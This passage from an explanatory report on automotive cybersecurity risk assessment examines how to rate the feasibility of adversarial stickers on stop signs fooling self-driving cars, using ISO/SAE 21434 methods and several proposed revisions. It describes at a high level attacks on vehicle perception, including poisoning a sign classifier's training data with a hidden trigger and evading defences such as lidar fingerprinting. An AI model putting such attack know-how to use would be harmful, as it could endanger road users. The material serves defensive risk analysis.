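Attacks using digital billboards are an exception because they may not need a person at each site. The NIS Cooperation Group describes an experiment in which researchers embedded a false road sign in a billboard advertisement and made a car's driver-assistance system stop the car in the middle of the road. An attacker who broke into a billboard operator's network might show the same image to vehicle cameras in many places.

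The scale of network attacks is therefore a good reason to worry more about the total harm they could do, but not to rate them as easier to carry out. A flaw that exposes a million cars may still take experts months to find, and when the damage scenario is one fatal collision, the attacker needs to reach only one car.

### Traffic cones in Denver

A man in Denver has repeatedly interfered with driverless cars on public roads, using traffic cones instead of computed patterns. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports that police attribute about 30 incidents to him since Waymo began service there in September 2026. He stops a car by pulling up in front of it and sets out cones, which the software treats as the edge of a no-go zone. He then throws eggs at the car, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann,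 2026).

Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) traces the man's car registration to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride-hailing firm, which suggests a grievance but does not prove one. The district attorney's office did not believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage, but it was still collecting evidence. Waymo put its costs at about $2,000.

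This is at most a borderline perception attack, because the cars recognise the cones correctly but wrongly treat them as a genuine closure. The man also blocks the cars with his own vehicle first, so the cones are only partly responsible for trapping them. Tangermann mentions earlier protesters who immobilised Waymo cars by obstructing their cameras with cones, a clearer case of interfering with a sensor.

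The Denver incidents partly fit Chakraborty and Chen's ranking, since the man uses cheap objects that anyone can carry. They fit less well on stealthiness, because he has carried on even though witnesses have described his beard and ponytail and the police know which car he drives. Being seen may not deter someone who expects a small penalty or none. Someone who wanted to cause a fatal crash would face a far more serious penalty, so the frequency of pranks is weak evidence about the frequency of attempts to kill.

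### What the incident counts include

Statistics by attack route appear to support the attack-vector method. Upstream's *Ransomware Attacks on Automotive and Smart Mobility More Than Doubled in 2025* (2026) analyses 494 publicly reported incidents from 2025. Attackers acted remotely in 92 per cent of them, and 86 per cent of those remote attacks (about 79 per cent of all incidents) required no physical proximity. Upstream estimates that 61 per cent of the incidents could have affected thousands to millions of vehicles or other assets.

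Upstream, whose backers include BMW, Hyundai and Volvo Group, sells security monitoring for connected vehicles, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to remote attacks. Its figures may still be accurate, but the incidents cover much more than attacks on moving cars. Data and privacy breaches featured in 68 per cent of them and ransomware in 44 per cent. The theft of a customer database is a remote attack on the car industry, but it is little evidence of how likely someone is to interfere with a car's brakes.

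VicOne's *2026 Automotive Cybersecurity Report* (2026) gives 610 cases for 2025, nearly a quarter more than Upstream. VicOne's *Situational Awareness Report* (2026) gives 477 for April to June 2026. Of these, 230 affected company IT systems and 168 systems inside vehicles. The other categories are factory and other operational systems, charging equipment, servers for connected vehicles and phone apps.

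VicOne also sells vehicle security products, and it cautions that its figures do not represent every incident worldwide. It has no separate category for sensors or the objects they detect. Its example incidents include a research demonstration in which a car accepted unauthorised software through its USB port, so not every entry records a criminal attack. A sticker on a road sign would more likely appear in a council's maintenance records or a police report on vandalism, which neither company is likely to search for cyberattacks.

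The figures are more useful as evidence of motive. Ransomware is profitable, and criminals have begun to use the same idea against cars. Upstream describes an attack in mid-2025 in which criminals used a companion app to lock owners out of their vehicles, took control of the ignition and door locks, and demanded payment. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign has no obvious way to collect a ransom. The profit motive therefore supports a higher likelihood rating for remote theft and extortion, but not necessarily for remote attacks that cause crashes. The NIS Cooperation Group's examples of remote control of a car's steering or brakes all come from researchers.

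### What an absence of cases can show

A long period without a known attack puts some limit on how common the attack can be. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Stumpf. Suppose nobody successfully used an altered sign against them in that time. Dividing 3 by the number of miles, a standard statistical rule for events that have never occurred, gives an upper limit of one attack per 90 million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. At Waymo's current 4 million miles a week, that still allows one about every five months.

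The limit is much looser if some attacks go unrecognised. If the company would identify only one attack in ten, the same record is compatible with one attack per 9 million miles, or roughly one every two weeks. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful because a newly published design could prompt many imitators.

Many attacks would probably go unrecognised. The NIS Cooperation Group warns that an attack on onboard AI would be difficult to prove and attribute because the systems are so complex. A sticker may be gone by the time anyone inspects the sign. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that many engineers regard misleading inputs as a performance problem, not a security problem. A company with that view might record an attack as a recognition error and retrain the classifier without telling its security team.

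Evidence from outside the car industry suggests that some attacks on AI go unreported in the news. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of machine learning practitioners, found cases of misleading inputs and poisoned training data in practice, though fewer than ordinary security incidents. The survey did not focus on vehicles, so it doesn't show how often they are attacked in these ways.

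Most of the record also comes from cars with a human driver, who would usually brake for an altered stop sign, so there would be no crash to investigate. The absence of known crashes among these cars is therefore weak evidence about cars that drive themselves.

The lack of cases is reasonable evidence that harmful sign attacks have been rare so far, but hardly any evidence that they are difficult. An engineer shouldn't lower a feasibility rating because of this lack of cases, especially if a test has already shown that the attack works on the car. A manufacturer can make the record more informative by saving the camera images whenever the classifier contradicts the map and having someone check whether the sign was altered.

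## From ratings to a risk value and a treatment decision

Engineers combine the feasibility rating with the impact rating to get a risk value from 1 to 5, which helps them decide whether to act. Breier and Hou report from experience that organisations commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), which describes the automated TARA tool DefenseWeaver, recommends penetration testing for risks at about the same value or higher. For a sticker on a stop sign, the choice of rating method can determine whether the risk value reaches 3.

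### The matrix and the formula

Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami (2024), in *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems*, reproduce the example risk matrix from the standard's Annex H. The standard also gives an example formula:

*R* = 1 + *I* × *F*

*R* is the risk value, and *I* and *F* are numbers that stand for the impact and feasibility levels. In each cell below, the first number comes from the matrix and the second from the formula.

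| Impact | Very low feasibility (*F* = 0) | Low (*F* = 1) | Medium (*F* = 1.5) | High (*F* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (*I* = 2) | 2 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 |
| Major (*I* = 1.5) | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2.5 | 3 / 3.25 | 4 / 4 |
| Moderate (*I* = 1) | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2.5 | 3 / 3 |
| Negligible (*I* = 0) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

ISO/SAE 21434 requires "a value between (and including) 1 and 5", which allows fractions, so a company that wants whole numbers needs a rounding rule. If it rounds down, the formula and the matrix agree in every cell except the one for severe impact and very low feasibility. *F* is 0 in that cell, so the formula gives a potentially fatal attack the same risk value as one that harms nobody.

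The table below applies both to the stop-sign sticker, using ratings from the earlier worked examples. The damage is a collision with life-threatening injuries, so the impact is severe throughout.

| How the engineer rates the sticker | Feasibility | Risk by matrix | Risk by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential, follower with a finished pattern | High | 5 | 5 |
| Attack potential, first attacker with confidential knowledge and a month's work | Medium | 4 | 4 |
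| Attack potential, first attacker with public knowledge and six months' work | Low | 3 | 3 |
| Attack vector, read as physical | Very low | 2 | 1 |

The same sticker can therefore have any whole-number risk value from 1 to 5. A company that acts only on risk values of 3 or higher would do nothing about it in the last case, whether it uses the matrix or the formula.

The risk value also depends on which damage scenario the engineer is rating. A highly feasible sticker attack has a risk value of 5 for a collision. If the car runs the stop sign without hitting anyone, the risk value is 3, provided the engineer follows Ghosh in rating a traffic violation as moderate. Within one damage scenario, engineers may skip any impact category that they can argue is less critical. They don't need to work out the financial cost of a fatal collision, for example.

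Two quite different attacks can get the same risk value, so Merola and colleagues use fuzzy logic, which lets a rating belong partly to two neighbouring levels. The easiest possible sticker attack on a camera lens has a CVSS exploitability score of 0.91, just inside the very low band. On their scale, that counts as 22 per cent low and 78 per cent very low, so with severe impact the risk value falls between 2 and 3. This shows that the attack is near a boundary, but CVSS still limits how high a physical attack can score.

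### Why the easiest path sets the risk

When a threat scenario has several attack paths, the one with the highest feasibility rating normally determines the risk value. The standard gives this rule as an example rather than a requirement, but it makes sense because attackers can choose the easiest path.

If the three attack-potential ratings for the stop sign in the table describe paths to the same threat scenario, the easiest path, the follower's, determines the feasibility. Feasibility is therefore high and the risk value is 5, even though the other two paths take months of work.

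The rule applies to alternative paths, not to the steps within one path. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) proposes a way to rate attacks drawn as branching diagrams. The method adds up the resources and knowledge required when an attacker has to complete several steps, and uses the easiest action when any one of several will do. The first attacker has to compute the pattern, print it and put it on the sign, so an engineer can't rate that path by the last step alone. A later attacker who already has the pattern can skip the computing.

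The follower's path exists only if someone has published a pattern that works on this car. Most of the published patches that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed. Without a working pattern, the highest remaining rating in this example is medium, and the risk value is 4. If someone published a working pattern, the risk value would rise to 5.

Taking the highest rating also requires the engineer to rate every path by the same method. If a sticker on the sign is rated by attack potential and one on the lens by attack vector, the lens sticker's feasibility rating is always very low and can never set the risk. The highest rating also doesn't depend on the number of paths, so closing nine out of ten equally easy ones leaves the risk value unchanged.

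### Four ways to treat the sticker

A manufacturer can't keep stickers off stop signs, but it can avoid the risk by not letting the car depend on those signs. It might allow the car to drive itself only on motorways, or only through junctions whose signs are on its map. These limits would make the car less useful, so manufacturers are likely to prefer this option early in development, before advertising the function.

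To reduce the risk, the engineers set a cybersecurity goal, for instance that a manipulated stop sign must not cause the car to enter a junction without stopping. They then derive requirements for the camera, the map and the planning software. Wording the goal in terms of what the car does helps, because a map that corrects a misread sign then counts towards meeting the goal. It would not count if the goal were that the classifier must never misread a sign.

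To share the risk, the manufacturer could require its camera supplier to test each software release against newly published patterns and to pay part of the cost of a recall. An insurer could cover compensation claims. But insurance doesn't protect anyone at the junction, and the standard rates harm from the road user's point of view. Insurance is therefore a poor treatment for a severe safety risk unless the manufacturer also acts to prevent the crash.

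The manufacturer of a Level 2 car might retain the risk on the grounds that an attentive driver will brake. The standard's rules on vulnerabilities require that "no unreasonable risks remain", so a manufacturer would need strong reasons to retain a risk of 5. Retaining a risk of 1 or 2 is much easier to justify, and the sticker gets one of those values if the engineer classifies it as a physical attack.

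The standard allows a manufacturer to combine these options. For example, the manufacturer could add a map check, make the supplier responsible for testing the classifier, and retain the remaining risk at junctions missing from the map.

### What a claim records and what reopens it

When a manufacturer shares or retains a risk, it records its rationale as a cybersecurity claim. "The driver will brake" is a rationale, but someone who reads it five years later can't tell what it depended on. A useful claim for the sticker would also include:

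- the impact and feasibility ratings, the rating method, and whether the attacker is the first or a follower
- the assumptions, such as an attentive driver or a map that contains every permanent stop sign
- the evidence, including which patterns the engineers tested, on which version of the classifier
- the events that would reopen the decision.

For attacks on chips, Breier and Hou reopen a treatment decision when the architecture or the expected attackers change, when engineers add a new key or security decision to their inventory, or when someone publishes an attack on a component family used in the item. It would also make sense to reopen a decision about a sign classifier when engineers retrain the neural network, switch to a new camera, or use the same system at a higher level of automation, or when someone publishes a new attack pattern.

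The standard links claims to monitoring. The manufacturer selects information sources, such as researchers, suppliers and government bodies, and defines triggers, such as keywords or component names, for sorting what it collects. Suppose a research group releases a stop-sign pattern, and the words "traffic sign recognition" trigger a review. The engineers check whether the finding reveals a weakness in their car, ideally by printing the pattern and driving past it. If the car misreads the sign, they analyse whether an attacker could exploit the weakness. If so, the weakness is a vulnerability, and they have to either assess and treat the risk or remove the vulnerability.

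Under the attack-potential method, the new pattern can change the outcome. If the engineers rated the attack for someone who needed six months, feasibility was low and the risk value was 3. Now that a follower can print the pattern, feasibility is high and the risk value is 5.

Under the attack-vector method, the review may end without any change. If the engineers classify the sticker's attack vector as physical, its feasibility rating is very low both before and after publication. The standard gives a very low feasibility rating as an example of a reason not to treat a weakness as a vulnerability. The company must justify this decision, but it could do so by citing the rating. It would then have followed the monitoring process without acting on a sticker that it had seen mislead its own car.

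### Rating the attack again after adding a control

After adding a control, the engineers rate each attack path again for an attacker who has to get past that control. *Risk Assessment Graphs* illustrates this with a break-in at a computer centre. Restricting physical access raises the resources and knowledge the attacker needs, which lowers the ease of the break-in from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale. But the attacker can still get the password by looking over an administrator's shoulder, an attack rated 4, so the overall feasibility stays at 4.

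A map cross-check on a self-driving car can have the same result. Suppose the car stops if either its camera or its map shows a stop sign. A sticker would not work at a mapped junction, so a follower would have to find an unmapped sign, perhaps a temporary one at roadworks. This could raise the rating for knowledge of the item from public to restricted (3) and the rating for window of opportunity from easy to moderate (4). The sum would rise from 1 to 7, still well within the high band.

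The attacker could instead tamper with the map. If that takes a month (4), an expert (6), confidential knowledge (7) and specialised equipment (4), with easy access to the sign (1), the sum is 22 and feasibility is low. But attacking at the unmapped junction is still easier, so the threat scenario's risk value remains 5.

The map check has made most junctions much safer, but a single rating doesn't show this. The engineers could split the threat scenario into mapped and unmapped junctions. The risk at mapped junctions would fall to 3, while the risk at unmapped junctions would stay at 5 and need its own treatment. They should also rate false stop signs again, because a car that stops whenever either source shows a sign will still stop for a fake one.

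Robust training, in which developers train the neural network on manipulated images so that such patterns fool it less often, mainly raises elapsed time. If an expert with public knowledge could find a working pattern in a month before the training, the sum was 11 and feasibility was high. If the search now takes six months, the sum is 24 and feasibility is low, so the risk value falls from 5 to 3. An old pattern may also stop working on the retrained network, in which case a follower can no longer attack by copying it. But if the expert publishes a new pattern, the next follower again needs only a printer, and the risk value returns to 5.

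Sensor fusion can raise the points for equipment and expertise, but only when the attacker has to deceive both sensors. In the earlier lidar example, a second device raised a follower's sum from 21 to 28, which lowers the risk value in the matrix from 3 to 2 if the impact is severe. Adding radar would not raise the points for a stop-sign sticker, because radar can't read the sign.

### Defences against an attacker who knows about them

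These ratings hold only if the control keeps working once attackers learn about it, which needs testing. In Sato and colleagues' 2025 lidar experiments, pulse fingerprinting largely stopped their ordinary removal attack, but not the version they modified to get around it. A manufacturer that had tested only the ordinary attack would have greatly overestimated its protection.

Khan and Hasan's 2026 experiment suggests that sensor fusion offers little protection once an attacker can make both sensors agree, although they tested this only on edited recordings.

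An informed attacker may also choose a different goal. If a real sign is hard to hide because the car stores the signs it detects, the attacker can show the car a false sign instead. This worked well on two commercial cars in Ma and colleagues' 2025 tests.

None of these experiments tested a map check or a robustly trained sign classifier against an attack designed to evade it. The wider research is active but not easy to apply. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri's *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* reviews 237 works available by May 2025, of which 115 propose, test or survey defences. It also proposes a score for comparing defences, based on speed, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and resource use. Adaptability is the closest of these to what matters for a TARA, but a defence that copes with many new attacks can still fail against one designed to defeat it.

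An engineer should therefore be cautious about adding points for a control that nobody has tried to defeat. For robust training, a fair test would give the testers the retrained network and time to compute new patterns. Trying only the old patterns would show that attackers who relied on them have to start again, but not how long a new attacker would need to defeat the retrained network.

### Assurance levels and feasibility targets

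How thoroughly a manufacturer tests its controls can depend on their cybersecurity assurance level (CAL). A CAL sets how rigorous the engineering work must be. It doesn't measure risk or the strength of a control. Annex E of the standard describes four levels, and in its example table the level depends on impact and attack vector. Breier and Hou point out that physical attacks get the lowest level in each row, which is CAL1 for moderate and major impact and CAL2 for severe. If an engineer classifies the stop-sign sticker as a physical attack, it gets CAL2, even if a follower can carry it out in an afternoon.

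Lightman (2025) explains in *Overview of PAS 8475* that a CAL should rest on stable factors because risk can change over time. Engineers assign the level at the concept stage and can't easily repeat years of development whenever someone publishes a new attack. This is a reason to use the attack vector, since the route of an attack is more stable than the time it takes. However, engineers can't agree on the route for a sticker, so the level may be wrong even if it is stable.

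According to Wooderson (2026), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, each requirement inherits the assurance level of its cybersecurity goal, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements. A camera controller might therefore get a high level because it also has to resist network attacks. This would make its development more rigorous, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone tests it with signs altered by stickers. Wooderson's examples of test methods include penetration testing, fuzz testing (feeding software malformed data) and code analysis. A penetration test could include altered signs, but only if the engineers asked for them.

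ISO/SAE PAS 8475, the planned companion document, develops these levels further. Lightman describes a draft with three levels (basic, intermediate and advanced) instead of four. Wooderson proposes using them to decide who should assess the finished work. CAL1 would not require an assessment, CAL2 would require an assessor from another team, and CAL3 would require an assessor independent of the department that did the work. Because the draft has fewer levels, a company should state whether "CAL2" refers to the draft or to Annex E.

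The document also introduces targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the rating a path should have after the engineers add controls. In Lightman's example, a customer buys a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The customer sets a target of TAF 1 for the component's communication path, which means the controls must reduce feasibility to medium. The supplier can work towards this target without seeing the customer's whole design.

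A carmaker could set a similar target for its camera supplier, such as low feasibility for a stop-sign sticker attack. The contract would have to specify the rating method and which attacker to rate. If the supplier may classify the sticker as a physical attack, its feasibility is already very low, and the supplier meets the target without changing anything. If the supplier may rate only the first attacker, an attack that takes six months to develop from public knowledge meets the target, even if a later attacker can copy it in a day.

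DIN still lists PAS 8475 as a July 2026 draft, and Breier and Hou describe the document as "under publication". Wooderson says that such a specification, once published, remains valid for three years and can be extended once for three more. Targeted attack feasibility is due to appear only in an informative annex, so a supplier will have to meet a target only if its customer writes one into the contract.

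## Proposed changes to the feasibility rating

Several research groups have proposed changes to how engineers rate feasibility. Some add factors or draw on outside data, while others restrict what an engineer may assume about the attacker and the car.

The stop-sign sticker is a good test of these proposals because its current rating ranges from high to low, depending on the attacker. Under the attack-potential method, an attacker who reuses a finished pattern scores 1 point, which is high feasibility. An attacker who has to develop the pattern scores 18 (medium) with confidential knowledge and a month's work, or 24 (low) with public knowledge and six months' work. A change is useful if it gives a car that resists the sticker a lower feasibility rating than a car that doesn't, and if two analysts who apply it reach the same result.

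### Adding a sixth factor

None of the five attack-potential factors directly measures how well a car's neural network copes with manipulated images. Ghosh therefore adds a sixth, the robustness factor:

Attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge + window of opportunity + equipment + robustness

A more robust network gets more points, which lowers the attack's feasibility. The score reflects how the network performs in normal scenes, in abnormal ones and under attack. Ghosh's total runs from 0 to 18 and has three bands: 0 to 6, 7 to 12, and 13 to 18. The dissertation applies it to three cases:

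| Case | Five standard factors | Robustness | Sum | Published feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed posters against speed-limit recognition, with a defence | 14 | 3 | 17 | Low |
| Patch on the back of a truck, with several defences | 7 | 2 | 9 | Moderate |
| Traffic-cone detection, with no defence | 7 | 1 | 8 | High |

The last rating looks like a mistake, since a sum of 8 belongs in the middle band.

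Ghosh acknowledges that no standard measure of robustness exists, and converts whatever measure the original researchers published into points. In the first case, an accuracy of 80 to 90 per cent counts as good. The second case uses AUROC, which measures how well a method tells two classes apart. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a result of 0.5 to 0.6 counts as poor but still earns 2 points. In the third case, the network was 65.8 per cent accurate in abnormal scenes, and Ghosh assumes it would do badly under attack. Without a rule for converting these measures, two analysts could easily give the same network different scores.

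The maximum of 18 on Ghosh's scale is also a problem. It would suit six factors scored from 0 to 3, but the posters are given 4 for time and 4 for equipment, which are values from the standard's table. Under that table, the first attacker who spends six months on a stop-sign pattern scores 24, which is above the maximum.

If an engineer keeps the standard's bands and gives the sign classifier 3 points for robustness, one first attacker's sum rises from 24 to 27, which lowers the rating to very low. The other first attacker's sum rises from 18 to 21, which lowers the rating to low. The follower's sum rises from 1 to 4, but the rating stays high. That is reasonable for a follower whose pattern already works on the car, because the network's performance against other patterns doesn't matter.

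For the first attackers, however, the extra points probably count the same obstacle twice. A robust network takes longer to fool, and the elapsed-time score already covers this. Ghosh observes that an attacker needs less time, expertise and equipment when robustness is low. It would be better to use the robustness tests as evidence for the elapsed-time score than to score them separately.

Ghosh's risk formula, which divides the risk value by a term for controllability (*C*) and detectability (*D*), has a similar problem:

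*R* = (1 + *I* × *F*) / (1 + *C* + *D*)

Ghosh gives no procedure for measuring *C* or *D*, and the result is very sensitive to them. If nobody detects a follower's sticker (*D* = 0), an analyst who thinks the driver has no control (*C* = 0) leaves the risk at 5, while one who thinks the driver has some (*C* = 1) halves it to 2.5. In a company that acts on risks of 3 or more, only the first analyst would ask for a countermeasure.

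The new impact scale runs from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 2. If *F* can still reach 2, the numerator can reach 7, so the risk value of an attack that nobody can control or detect could exceed the standard's maximum of 5.

Detectability is easier to measure when a vehicle has a monitor to test. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) propose adjusting the risk value by how often the vehicle's intrusion detectors respond to an attack. For a sign classifier, the equivalent might be the share of altered signs that a map comparison flags.

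In *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) add a different sixth factor, the car's SAE level of automation. They reason that an attack is more likely to succeed if no driver or remote operator can step in to limit it. In their example, the feasibility of falsifying satellite-navigation data can rise from medium to high when the car is Level 5 instead of Level 4.

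Two analysts can easily agree on this factor because the manufacturer specifies the level. But the attacker prints the same pattern and puts it on the same sign whoever is driving. The factor therefore mixes the attacker's effort with the chance that a human prevents the harm, and that chance belongs among the recorded assumptions.

TARA 2.0 scores each factor on four levels, from 0 to 3. This less prominent part of the proposal may be more useful for stickers, because a small error in estimating the time can change the sum by only one point. In the standard's table, four weeks and six weeks differ by 13 points.

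Benyahya and colleagues also try to show how far a rating depends on opinion. The experts score themselves from 0 to 1 on certainty, peer review, use of measuring or automated tools, and impartiality. The average, called an "objectivity index", appears on a chart beside impact and feasibility. In the worked example, impartiality gets 0.5 because the experts came from carmakers. This record helps a reviewer, but it doesn't make the ratings agree, since one analyst could rate the sticker low and another high, both with an index of 0.8.

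### Replacing judgement with data

In *RMF* (2024), Schröder and Breier tried to measure an attacker's effort instead of estimating it. They tested training-data poisoning, rather than stickers, on a traffic-sign classifier. In a poisoning attack, the attacker manipulates training images so that a hidden trigger later changes how the network classifies a sign. When they manipulated half of the training images, the network's accuracy fell from 94 to 6 per cent.

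They counted 21 steps, or intermediate goals that the attacker has to achieve, such as choosing a trigger or training a substitute classifier. Ten concerned the knowledge required, six the attacker's goal, and five whether the attack aimed at a specific class or a random one. The attack took 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes), including training the network, and used 9 per cent of the processor's capacity and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory.

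Schröder and Breier concluded that they could not reduce the effort to one value, because no common unit combines steps, seconds and memory. They also had no measurements of other attacks, so they couldn't tell whether 21 steps is a lot. (Their damage score has a separate problem. They add up four measures of lost performance and report 4.62, but each can contribute at most 1, and the published figures add up to about 3.89.)

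Another laboratory with the same software and computer could probably reproduce the time and memory use. The number of steps is harder to reproduce because it depends on how finely someone divides the work. The measurements also don't cover how the attacker gets access to half the training images, which may be the hardest part. An engineer who scored elapsed time from the 17 minutes alone would give it 0 points.

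A similar study of stickers would have to record failed prints and test drives as well as computing time. This could give engineers much better evidence for the time and equipment scores, although they would still have to decide whether to rate the first attacker or someone who copies the attack.

Oberti and colleagues reorder the attack-vector table according to how much attention attacks receive on Twitter. Their PSP framework, named after PUNCH Softronix and the Politecnico di Torino, searches for hashtags such as "dpfdelete" (disabling a diesel particulate filter) and calculates an index from the posts' views, interactions and popularity.

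The new order applies only to "insider" attacks, which the vehicle's owner knows about and approves, such as reprogramming an engine controller. The standard's table rates the feasibility of this attack as very low if it requires physical access, even though owners have plenty of time with their vehicles and can pay a workshop to do it. The framework corrects this, but the result depends on which posts it includes. Physical attacks ranked highest in the analysis of all posts, while local attacks through the diagnostic socket ranked highest in the analysis of recent posts.

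The framework doesn't change the feasibility rating of an attack that puts a sticker on a stop sign. The drivers who pass the sign have not agreed to the attack, so the framework classifies it as an "outsider" attack and keeps the standard's weights. Even for insider attacks, the index measures how popular an attack is, which is closer to likelihood than to feasibility.

PSP also includes a financial calculation for insider attacks. For excavators in Europe, Oberti and colleagues estimate 1,406 potential buyers of a device that disables the filter, at €360 each. This gives a market of €506,160 a year. With a margin of €310 per device and three competing sellers, each seller could recover a development cost of

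1,406 × €310 / 3 ≈ €145,286

They conclude that the filter's protection should withstand an attacker who invests that much. This gives a security team a concrete target and takes account of motive. But it works only for attacks that someone can sell, and there is no obvious market for a sticker that makes other people's cars miss a stop sign.

A newer proposal, *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), covers digital and physical attacks on machine-learning systems in general. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system and one chosen type of attacker, including how easily that attacker could manipulate the model's inputs. Software then matches the answers to the conditions that each known attack requires, looks up success rates from published experiments on similar systems, and ranks the attacks by risk. Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six applications, including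 an email security system, and report that the results agreed closely with experts' analysis.

Success rates are a useful addition because the standard's five factors don't include them. For the sticker, though, the score would depend heavily on which experiments the software retrieved, since published patches worked far less often on the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested than in the original papers. Two analysts who gave identical answers would probably get similar scores, but both scores could be far too high for the car they were assessing.

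### No credit for untested resistance

Breier and Hou leave the standard's factors, bands and risk matrix unchanged. Instead, they limit what engineers may assume when they rate attacks on the chips in a vehicle's controllers:

- **Follower:** rate the effort of someone who repeats a known attack, unless evidence shows that the attacker must redo the preparatory work for every unit.
- **Access:** set the window of opportunity for the attacker with the widest access among those who could cause the damage.
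- **No credit:** assume that the part has no special resistance until the required evidence exists.
- **Evidence:** once it exists, use the scores that it supports and refer to it in the rating.

They also treat knowledge of the item as public, unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and can't recover it from a second-hand unit.

The evidence required depends on the attack's impact and reach. If the impact is severe but confined to one vehicle, a summary of an evaluation by the supplier or a third party is enough. The engineers need test results they can review themselves if the attack exposes a secret shared by many vehicles or defeats a check that other protections depend on, or if someone has published an attack on a similar component. A description of a countermeasure does not count as evidence, because it shows that the protection exists but not how strong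 it is.

In one worked example, an attacker tries to extract keys from a security module by measuring its power consumption. The supplier provides an evaluation summary that supports a sum of 27, which gives very low feasibility and a risk value of 2. Without the summary, the sum would be 8, which would give high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

Applying these rules to a stop-sign sticker is an extrapolation, because Breier and Hou do not extend them to sensor attacks. The engineer would start with the follower's sum of 1, which gives high feasibility and, for a fatal collision, a risk value of 5. Cars of the same model usually run the same neural network, so a pattern that fools one is likely to fool the others, much as a key shared by a whole fleet exposes every car in it. This suggests that the stricter requirement should apply and a supplier's summary would not be enough.

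The manufacturer could then lower the rating by testing. If existing patterns failed and experts with public knowledge needed six months to find one that fooled the car, the sum would be 24 and the feasibility low. A car fooled by published patterns would keep its high rating. The rules therefore give resistant and vulnerable cars different ratings, which the attack-vector method does not.

The starting assumption is the weakest part of this extrapolation, because Breier and Hou base their default scores on published attacks on chips, and no equivalent table exists for road signs. Assuming that a follower already has a working pattern may also be too pessimistic, since most published sign patches failed on production cars. A less pessimistic default would be an expert who rebuilds a published method within a month. That attacker scores 11 points, so the feasibility would still be high.

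The rules would rate some perception attacks below high feasibility. For example, a follower's laser attack on a lidar would still score 21, which is low. The manufacturer could claim extra points for pulse fingerprinting only after testing it against the attack designed to get around it.

Two analysts who follow these rules should agree more often, since both must rate the same attacker and start from the same assumption about resistance. Breier and Hou plan to test this in a study with independent teams. Analysts could disagree again once the test results arrive, for instance over whether three weeks of failed attempts justify a score for one month or six.

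Their check against ten published attacks is encouraging. If the impact was at least major, the rules would have required test results for eight of the attacks and documentation for the other two. But all ten attacks had succeeded, so the check can't show how often the rules would require evidence for a part that was already secure.

### A joint analysis of hazards and threats

A classifier may misread a stop sign because of a sticker, which the TARA covers, or because of dirt, which safety engineers handle. Pavlitska and colleagues combine the TARA with the hazard analysis and risk assessment of ISO 26262 so that the security and safety teams start from the same description of the system.

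| Step | Hazard analysis | TARA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the item, jointly with the TARA | Define the item, jointly with the hazard analysis |
| 2 | Describe functions and driving situations | Identify assets and security goals |
| 3 | Identify hazards | Identify threat scenarios |
| 4 and 5 | Rate severity, exposure and controllability, and derive a safety integrity level | Rate impact and feasibility, and derive a risk level |
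| 6 | Set safety goals | Decide how to treat the risk |

Applying the workflow to five weaknesses of neural networks brings up threats that a list of known attacks might miss. The weaknesses are poor generalisation, high computing demands, opaque decisions, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. For example, safety engineers ask whether a slow network could make the car brake too late. The security team then asks whether someone could slow the network down deliberately, perhaps with flickering lights. Opaque decisions are not directly dangerous, but they make it easier for an attacker to cause errors that nobody can trace.

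For the stop sign, the joint analysis would help the teams use the same assumptions about the map and the driver. They might also find that one map check protects against both dirt and stickers. The separate ratings are still necessary, because knowing how often signs are dirty doesn't help the teams estimate how easily someone can alter a clean one.

The workflow does not change how engineers rate feasibility, so they could still rate the sticker attack's feasibility as either very low or high. Pavlitska and colleagues also describe risk as low, medium or high, which a company would have to convert to the standard's scale of 1 to 5.

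### Testing, comparability and changing ratings

Breier and Hou's rules would probably require the most testing. They consider it economically unrealistic to test every controller against every physical attack, so they require test results only for some attack paths. Printing signs and driving past them takes much less equipment than laser or chip tests. Computing new patterns takes longer. An expert may need a month or more, and the manufacturer would have to repeat at least part of the work whenever it retrained the network. A manufacturer could skip the tests, but would then have to rate the feasibility of the sticker attack as high.

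Changing the scales requires less testing but makes companies' ratings harder to compare. Ghosh and TARA 2.0 both use a maximum total of 18, but one total includes the robustness of the network and the other the level of automation. A supplier that sold the same camera to two carmakers using these methods would have to rate it twice, and neither total would be comparable with one from Annex G. Breier and Hou's rules cause fewer such problems because they keep the standard's scales. Even so, a "low" backed by tests would mean something different from a "low" that another company reached by rating only the first attacker.

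Some ratings would also change more often than others. If engineers rate the first attacker, publishing a working pattern can immediately raise the sticker's rating from low to high. Under the no-credit rule, the sticker starts at high, so a new publication affects only manufacturers that have already earned a lower rating. FRAME's scores can change whenever someone adds an experiment to its dataset. PSP's can change because people post about different attacks, even if the vehicle and the work involved stay the same.

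Frequent changes to the rating are awkward in a supply contract, because a camera could meet its feasibility target on delivery and miss it a month later. The carmaker and supplier could agree on a dated list of published attacks that the camera must resist, and agree separately who pays for tests against later attacks.
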